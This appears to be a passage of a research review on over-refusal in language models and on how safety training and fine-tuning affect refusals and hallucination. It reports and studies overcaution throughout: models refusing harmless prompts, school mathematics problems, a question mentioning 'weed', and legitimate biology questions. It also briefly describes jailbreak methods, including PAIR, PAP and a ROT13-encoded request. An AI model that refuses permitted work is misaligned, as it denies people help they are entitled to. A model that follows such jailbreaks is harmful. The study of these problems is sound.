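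To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote the cleaned prompts to be less and less like the originals, until the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office. They fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, modified to refuse very little, on refusals mixed with harmless instructions. Its refusal rate rose from 4% to 71% on the cleaned prompts and from 2% to 45% on the most distant rewrites.

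This fits the learning-dynamics account, since shared wording is one reason two prompts might have similar gradients. In the toy model, "how do I kill" is the trigger. But exact phrases can't fully explain the refusals, because the model still refused almost half of the rewrites that had lost most of the original wording.

### Separating harmful prompts from look-alikes

Lu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive refinement, is a short extra stage before safety training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that look harmful. The loss makes the model's internal states at one middle layer more similar for prompts of the same kind and less similar for prompts of different kinds. In the toy model, reducing the similarity of the murder question and the Python question from 1 to 0.2 would limit refusal of the Python question to 8% instead of 50%.

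The next table compares it with standard safety training and with a version that adds the XSTest look-alikes to the SFT data. The table omits XSTest results because two of the methods used those prompts for training.

| Model and method | OR-Bench: harmless refused | OKTest: harmless refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B: standard | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| With look-alikes in SFT | 31% | 24% | 23% |
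| Contrastive refinement | 17% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: standard | 66% | 13% | 5% |
| With look-alikes in SFT | 47% | 15% | 5% |
| Contrastive refinement | 29% | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B: standard | 41% | 11% | 7% |
| With look-alikes in SFT | 41% | 13% | 9% |
| Contrastive refinement | 15% | 8% | 9% |

Over-refusal fell in all three models. Unsafe answers also fell in the smallest model but rose by one or two points in the others. General ability declined somewhat, with Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, dropping from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues expect the method to erase a little factual knowledge. They didn't measure hallucination, but a model that has lost facts must guess or abstain on more questions.

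Chen and colleagues had less success with contrastive refinement when they compared it with plain SFT on similar data in three older chat models. Plain SFT led to less over-refusal in 8 of 15 comparisons, and all three models were safer after it on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Plain SFT may have done well because a fifth of Chen and colleagues' training examples were look-alikes with helpful answers, compared with about 1% in Lu and colleagues' SFT mixture. A separate contrastive stage may add little when the SFT data already contains enough look-alikes.

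Their own method keeps a contrastive term and also edits the gradients. It finds the ten main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients and removes the part of each harmless look-alike's gradient that lies along them. This is meant to stop refusal training from interfering with what the model learns about look-alikes. Gemma 7B originally refused 30% of harmless XSTest prompts and gave unsafe answers to 10% of JailbreakBench requests. Plain SFT reduced these figures to 19% and 4%, and the new method reduced them to 8% and 3%. The method also reduced over-refusal on two benchmarks whose prompts were not used in training.

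### Harmless data that match the triggers

Adding ordinary instructions to the training data may not be enough. In the toy model, learning to answer "How do I install Python?" doesn't weaken the link between "how do I kill" and refusal. Learning to answer a harmless question that contains those words does, so the model has to recognise harmful requests by their mention of a human victim.

Xue and colleagues therefore paired their cleaned prompts with helpful answers to make training examples. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a widely used dataset. The table shows results for the uncensored Llama 3 model after SFT and after reinforcement learning with an automatic check for harmful answers.

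| Training | SORRY-Bench: harmful answered | OR-Bench-Hard: harmless refused | JailbreakBench: harmless refused | School mathematics refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 17% | 10% | 0% |
| SFT with Alpaca | 1% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| SFT with matched data | 8% | 59% | 56% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 8% | 98% | 67% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with matched data | 25% | 57% | 18% | 0% |

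The matched data greatly reduced over-refusal but increased harmful compliance. After SFT, this model refused more harmless requests than it had before training on all five of Xue and colleagues' tests, although they write that their method brings refusals below the original level.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the Alpaca version refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which don't even look like harmful requests. Lu and colleagues also mixed Alpaca with refusals, and their models still answered most harmless prompts on nearly all their tests. The wording of the harmless data does seem to matter, though. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with the most distant rewrites, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to 60%, while compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to 4%.

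### Do refusals also damage reasoning?

In an early paper, *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) claimed that refusals in training data make models worse at unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on chat data with and without refusals and similarly uninformative answers. The model trained without them scored 49.3% on MMLU, compared with 45.6% for the other model, and 28.1% compared with 22.6% on DROP, a reading test. But removing these answers cut the data by about a third, so the two models also differed in how many examples they saw and on what subjects. The largest relative gap, 33% on a coding test, was a difference of five problems out of 164.

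*Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training made reasoning models less accurate on reasoning tests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the loss was larger when the safety data were less like the model's own writing, and that rewriting the data to be more like it reduced the loss. Ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively.

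In ordinary chat models, the damage can be very small. Plain SFT with refusals changed MMLU scores by less than half a point in all three of Chen and colleagues' models. Unsuitable training data therefore seems to explain the losses better than refusals themselves do.

### Is the trade-off inevitable?

Suppose a model gives every prompt a harm score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of harmful prompts follow one centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

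| Distance between the centres | Threshold | Harmless refused | Harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

A model can refuse fewer harmless prompts and also answer fewer harmful ones only if it gets better at distinguishing between them. If models differed only in their refusal thresholds, those that refused more harmless prompts would always answer fewer harmful ones.

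Al Hasan and Biswas looked for this pattern in 21 open models, using four benchmarks and more than 7.1 million responses. They found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (−0.03). This result depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.4, a moderate trade-off. Harmful compliance was also hard to measure. The two judge models' estimates of it correlated at only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for over-refusal.

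*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found a much stronger trade-off in 24 mostly newer models tested on freshly generated prompts. The rank correlation between safety on harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones was 0.84. The table shows models from both studies, but their percentages can't be compared between studies.

| Study and model | Harmless refused | Harmful answered unsafely |
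|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas: Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Deniz and colleagues: Claude 3.5 | 32.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| Phi-4 | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 3.2% | 6.8% |

The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts on which models gave different responses, and many of these probably lie close to the line between harmful and harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models refuse harmless prompts near that line far more often than other harmless prompts. A trade-off should be strongest there, because a small change in the threshold for refusing affects many prompts.

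The trade-off isn't inevitable, despite the strong correlation. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 did better than Phi-4 on both measures, and Qwen2.5 made few errors of either kind. These models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. Contrastive refinement reduced both errors in the smallest Qwen model, and Chen and colleagues' method did the same in Gemma. At least some over-refusal therefore comes from poor separation of harmful and harmless requests, which training can improve.

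A model can refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones without declining factual questions that it could answer. Claude 3.5 refused almost a third of Deniz and colleagues' harmless prompts but abstained on only 3% of their factual questions.

Better separation of harmful and harmless requests can't resolve every case, because a student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin in the same words. *OR-Bench* (2024) points out that a model can respond without refusing or giving the full harmful answer, an option that work on safe completions has developed further.

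## Can written policies and output-based rewards reduce over-refusal?

A preference label records which answer a judge chose, but not the rule behind the choice. OpenAI has developed several ways to use the rules themselves in training. Rule-based rewards score each response against a checklist, deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model to recall the policy before it answers, and safe-completion training judges the answer's content rather than the user's apparent intent. Constitutional AI also uses written principles, but they are broad and leave the AI judge to decide what counts as harmful.

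### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes how human safety labels can go wrong. Some annotators who compared replies about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people in other countries. When the researchers first trained a model on human safety labels, it refused every harmless request in their test set. The labels had too few examples in which refusing a harmless request was ranked low, so the reward model had little evidence that a refusal could be a bad answer.

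Their alternative starts from a policy that sets the right type of response for each kind of request. Some requests call for a brief refusal, and a request for methods of self-harm calls for a more sympathetic one. Harmless requests call for full help, even if they involve classifying a text about something harmful. The researchers break this policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is

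R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each φ is a number based on the grader's probabilities, and the corresponding w is its weight. The sum has 18 to 23 terms, depending on the type of response the policy calls for.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, for example a good refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. Whenever response a should rank above response b, the loss is

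max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This falls to zero once *a* leads by at least one point. In the made-up example below, the user asks for something harmful, and the weights are +1.5 for refusing, −1 for criticising the user and −2 for complying.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Rule terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| Refusal that criticises the user | 0.5 | +1.5 − 1 | 1.0 |
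| Harmful answer | 2.0 | −2 | 0.0 |

On helpfulness alone, the harmful answer would score highest. With the rule terms, each response scores a full point above the next one down, so the loss is zero. The language model first goes through SFT on data that includes the good responses, and PPO then trains it on the total reward. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

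Members of the research team then judged responses from three large models without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| With human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. The model trained with rule-based rewards was somewhat less safe but refused only 3.0% of harmless requests. A developer could reach the same over-refusal rate by sending one request in twelve to the model trained on human labels and the rest to the model trained only on helpfulness, but 5.8% of the responses would then be unsafe. That is a higher share than with rule-based rewards, so those rewards did more than shift the threshold for refusing. The safety gap between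 rule-based rewards and human labels was wider on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, where an automated check found unsafe content in 4.0% of responses after rule-based rewards and 0.2% after human labels.

Over-refusal depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader Mu and colleagues tested judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged only 44%. With larger graders, the trained model refused fewer harmless requests, while its safety stayed about the same.

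### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with rule-based rewards has to infer the policy from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains the model on the policy's text instead. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety data. OpenAI gives it a safety-related prompt together with the relevant part of the policy and records its reasoning and answer. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and runs SFT on the remaining examples. The reasoning still cites the rules, so the model has to learn them to reproduce it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the answers, and no stage requires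 people to write or label answers by hand.

In one example, a user asks how to take payments for a porn site so that the police can't trace them. The user encodes the question with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the question, notes that running such a site may be legal but that hiding from the police suggests otherwise, and finds the rule about helping with wrongdoing. It then refuses.

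OpenAI reports that o1 resisted StrongREJECT's jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also more willing to answer XSTest's harmless prompts. The comparison doesn't show how much the policy text contributed, because o1 was also a new and more capable model, and any model that reasons before answering has a better chance to recognize a harmful request written in cipher. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed those jailbreaks for models without this kind of training. He also worries that, because a model judges the outputs during training, a mistake in the setup could grow as training continues, and people would check the results only afterwards.

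Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on small open models in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They fine-tuned each model on the same 500 harmful requests with different target responses: a stock refusal, reasoning that cites detailed rules, or reasoning from a brief rule and some worked cases. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, first as plain requests and then under two jailbreak methods, PAIR and PAP.

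| Model and training | Plain | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: no extra training | 0.6 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| Stock refusals | 0.0 | 37.1 | 9.0 |
| Detailed rules | 1.8 | 38.0 | 15.0 |
| Worked cases | 0.3 | 30.5 | 12.2 |
| Deepthought 8B: no extra training | 6.2 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Stock refusals | 0.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Detailed rules | 2.9 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Worked cases | 0.3 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

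Stock refusals gave the best protection in five of the six comparisons, but they also made the models much less helpful on XSTest's harmless prompts. Worked cases beat detailed rules on every measure, including helpfulness. Jin and colleagues also put the full rules in the prompt without training the models. This made every model they tested less helpful and raised PAIR's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 44% to 78%. They argue that a long list of rules draws the model's attention to the listed hazards and to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs.

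These results are a poor guide to OpenAI's own models, because the comparison of rules and cases used 500 examples and left out reinforcement learning. They do suggest that a model needs a certain amount of skill to apply a long policy sensibly. Other small reasoning models have had similar trouble. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) shows STAR-1, a method based on deliberative reasoning, leading a model to refuse a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". STAR-1 is also one of the two methods that sharply increased over-refusal in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*

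One possible reason is that these models stop reasoning as soon as a request looks dangerous. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model both for exploring harmful lines of thought and for ending with a safe answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model over-refused the least among a wide range of models.

### Safe-completion training

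A policy that allows only compliance or refusal causes problems even when a model has learned it perfectly. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used two prompts to ask o3 for the same details of a circuit for igniting pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. o3 supplied everything when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The information is equally dangerous in both cases, so at least one of the responses must be wrong.

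OpenAI therefore changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Refusal used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. Under the new policy, a question about the methods of car thieves gets a broad overview of well-known ones, but no instructions. Intent still matters, because a user who says they want to blow up a building should get a refusal, even to a general question.

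Training follows deliberative alignment, with changes to both stages. During SFT, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two reward models score the final response, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and an intermediate value for a borderline violation. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

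Here is how the reward might work for the pyrogen circuit, with invented scores.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete circuit specifications | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Relevant standards, advice to work under a licensed professional, what to look for in a data sheet | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus one specific component value | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

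Full compliance and a bare refusal earn the same low reward, and the general answer earns the most. Adding one specific value makes the answer slightly more helpful but lowers its safety score enough to reduce the total reward. Multiplying the scores also means that an answer with a safety score of s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. Rule-based rewards add their terms instead, so a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. For a harmless request, a full answer would earn 1.0 and a bare refusal 0.1, so the reward also discourages over-refusal.

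### The controlled experiment and GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues trained two models resembling o4-mini that differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with gpt-5-thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

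In the controlled comparison, the model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Among malicious prompts, it did slightly worse on requests for illicit help. The gap was larger between the deployed models, where gpt-5-thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

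People also compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgement of safety because they hadn't seen OpenAI's policy.

| Pair and training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusals) | 85% | 32% |
| gpt-5-thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

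The unsafe responses also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of gpt-5-thinking's.

The improvement didn't extend to every GPT-5 model and category. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI credits safe completions with making gpt-5-main safer than GPT-4o on requests for illicit help, but the model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Researchers who read the sexual-exploitation responses judged the violations to be low-severity.

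The helpfulness scores provide only limited evidence about over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues' automatic grader gave 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety education, 3 to partial help or a useful alternative, and 4 to a full answer. In the controlled pair, the largest gain, of more than one point, was on malicious requests. The model was right to decline those, so the gain reflects better refusals rather than fewer mistaken ones. Gains on harmless and dual-use requests were small but statistically significant. On the biology prompts, some of which only looked dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point. The averages also exclude unsafe responses, so they cover a somewhat different set of responses for each model.

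### Safe completion in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has continued to use the approach. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. Astra handled harmful requests better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 did, and was more helpful on legitimate ones. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add needless or judgmental caveats.

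The card's main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't break OpenAI's policy. A bare refusal counts as a safe completion, so a high rate means little without the separate result on harmless requests. OpenAI says it chose hard cases, built around conversations that its existing models weren't handling ideally. As with OpenAI's factuality tests, the error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use, and the choice of cases may favour newer models.

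Unnecessary refusals can fall overall without falling for every user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the model's system card, quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some tests of biological and chemical capability, which OpenAI attributes to safety training. The policy may require many of those refusals, but a biologist with a legitimate question could reasonably call them over-refusals.

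### Dependence on the policy and the grader

In the pyrogen example, the general answer received a reward of 0.60. If the safety grader missed the danger in the complete specifications and scored their safety at 0.7 instead of 0.1, their reward would be 0.70, and training would push the model towards full compliance. The general answer had the highest reward only because the example assumed that it was perfectly safe.

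That assumption often fails. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. A grader judged 58% of the general answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a weak point or explain how an attack works. When a model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail, only 19% of its answers were unsafe. Models may give general answers mostly when a request is especially risky, so the percentages don't prove that generality makes an answer less safe. But they are evidence against treating vagueness as a safety measure.

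The wording of a request still mattered. Uppaal and colleagues tested five phrasings of each ambiguous request. For a quarter of the requests, on average, a model answered some phrasings safely and others unsafely. GPT-5.4 scored highest for giving safe help, at 0.56 out of 1 against an average of 0.42, although it had also written the prompts. When shown a prompt again after answering it unsafely, it could often recognise that the request called for limits or a refusal, which suggests that knowing the policy and following it while writing are separate skills.

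These figures, too, depend on a grader, whose ratings of harm in dual-use responses differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. People differed from one another by 0.56.

Safe completions can also be rare. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take images as well as text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest safe-completion rate, at an average of 7.9%.

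Even a perfect grader would need a definition of refusal. Kim and Kim told their human evaluators to count a response as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. By that standard, the general answer about the pyrogen circuit is a refusal, and a licensed fireworks technician would probably consider it one too. If a test doesn't count such answers as refusals, a developer can lower the measured over-refusal rate by replacing short refusals with long ones. To show a real reduction, a test has to check whether people with harmless requests get what they asked for.

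### Do safe completions contain more false statements?

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains almost nothing that could be false. Yuan and colleagues print GPT-5's response to the pyrogen request, which names fire-safety standards, mentions federal regulations and describes what a manufacturer's data sheet should contain. The model could get any of these claims wrong. If a response makes ten independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 18%.

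But a safe completion can also replace full compliance. o3's answer to the same request included calculated currents, wire sizes and named battery models, so it had far more chances to be wrong than a general answer would. Safe-completion training could therefore add false statements where the older model refused and remove them where it complied. The net effect would depend on how often each happens and how accurate the general guidance is.

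The reward described by Yuan and colleagues doesn't specifically favour true guidance. Their definition of helpfulness covers whether a response serves the user's goals and offers clear, relevant alternatives. The instructions for their evaluation grader don't mention accuracy either, so an invented regulation could score as well as a real one unless the grader noticed it was invented. Mu and colleagues do include accuracy in their rule-based rewards, where one of the statements the grader checks is that the response is complete and accurate. However, they describe no way for the grader to look facts up, and they tested the trained models on general benchmarks such as MMLU, not for hallucination.

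Other researchers regard accuracy as part of a good safe response, and *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) includes it in the definition of an informative one. But researchers mostly test these responses for unsafe content. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) steer a model's internal states so that it refuses a harmful request and then offers an alternative. They report how many alternatives leak unsafe content, but not how many are false. OpenAI tested GPT-5's factuality on ordinary conversations and fact-seeking questions, and didn't report results for safe completions separately.

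No published study appears to have measured the factual accuracy of safe completions, so their effect on hallucination is unknown. OpenAI could measure it by fact-checking responses to the same prompts from the controlled pair of models it already has. It would need to report both the number of false claims per response and the share of claims that are false, because a model that stops refusing will make more true claims and more false ones.

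## Does supervised fine-tuning teach models to state facts they do not know?

A model first learns to write safe completions, like other long answers, by imitating examples during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These examples often come from people or stronger models and can include facts the model never learned. Many researchers suspect that training on such unfamiliar facts causes hallucination by teaching the model to assert things it does not know.

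The SFT loss makes it plausible that fine-tuning teaches models to state facts they do not know. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on the birthdays of 1,000 obscure people. At first the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over 365 dates, so the loss on each true date is −log(0.7/365), or about 6.26. If the model stops abstaining, the loss drops to log 365, or about 5.90, even though it hasn't learned any of the birthdays. To reduce the loss further, it has to memorise the dates one by one.

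### A controlled test with known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. To find out which answers the model already knew, they first asked it each question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

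| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, random draws sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size, with the share of unknown facts ranging from 0% to 100%. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen, especially when the training set contained many unknown facts.

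A straight line fits the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The model's actual accuracy with that mixture fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

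Training on unknown facts alone did much more damage. At the best stopping point, the model answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly, but after 50 passes through the training data it answered only 55.8% correctly. Training on "maybe known" facts gave a higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on highly known ones (40.5%), because it helped the model recall facts it knew less reliably.

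Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. For example, fine-tuning on the locations of obscure places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. Their accuracy scores can't directly confirm that. The model answered every question after ordinary fine-tuning, so the scores could not show a drop in abstentions, and the fall in accuracy came mostly from questions it used to get right. The study also covers only one model and short answers.

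### Guesses that copy the training answers

What a model does with questions it never could answer is the subject of Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that a model reduces its loss on unfamiliar training examples by learning one "blind guess" for all of them:

P_guess = the P that minimises Σ L(P, yᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

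Here yᵢ is the training answer to example i, L is the loss, and P is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. For the birthdays above, P_guess assigns equal probability to every date. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on P_guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 2 7B were trained on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first model's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, half of those answers were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were evenly spread in both sets. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

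On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave wrong answers more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The effect therefore depends on which questions carry the label, and a developer can choose those questions well only by testing what the base model knows.

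### Guessing or forgetting?

Another possible explanation for the falling accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment is that new facts damage old ones stored near them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), then designed a test to separate the two explanations. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that made-up places were in real countries. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

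New facts about places with realistic names did more damage than new facts about places with random identifiers, though the damage should have been equal if it came from practice at asserting unknown facts. After the model had learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real facts it had known was 39 points below its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Names that mixed the two styles caused drops in between. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the drop grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the base model's internal representations of the invented places became more similar to those of real cities.

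Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's store of facts as a single memory shared by old and new. Learning that a new place is in country a changes the score of country y for an old place by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, each k is the model's internal representation of a place, each u is the direction that represents an answer, and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the model's representations of Bergadena and Milan are. Refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless look-alikes in much the same way.

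*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that fine-tuning damages stored facts. In small models trained from scratch on invented biographies, fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the old ones. The models also began to make overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data as soon as they learned facts about individuals, so fine-tuning is not the only source of hallucination.

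Given these experiments, forgetting is the better explanation for errors on facts a model used to know. The experiments do not contradict Kang and colleagues' result, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model had previously answered correctly. Unfamiliar facts in the training data may well both overwrite some of what the model knew and set its default response to questions about facts it never knew.

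Forgetting is fairly easy to prevent. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. This cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. They also tried training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it answered 93% of the old questions correctly, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT.

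Real instruction data reduced accuracy on known facts less. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy finished only 2.6 points below the base model's, though it had been higher earlier in training. With the penalty, it finished 3.1 points above the base model's, and the quality of the model's responses did not fall. But SFT with the penalty still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, so the penalty may not reduce its guessing on unfamiliar questions.

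### Training only on what the model knows

Another approach, knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, limits the facts in the training answers to those the base model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 did something similar.

Fine-tuning a model on more accurate answers does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B retrieved documents to read, which raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on these biographies, without the documents. It ended up slightly less accurate (35.7%) than a copy fine-tuned on biographies the model had written unaided (37.9%).

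FLAME is a fine-tuning method that uses the model's own knowledge for factual prompts. A model first sorts the prompts by whether they need facts. Guided by five similar examples, the base model then writes the training answers for factual prompts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. FLAME keeps the human answers for other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.

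| Llama 2 70B, biographies | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT with FLAME | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

Training on human answers made the model write more, which added both true and false claims. FLAME reduced false claims by about seven per biography and true claims by about one. A judge model rated its general responses about as highly as those of the model trained on human answers.

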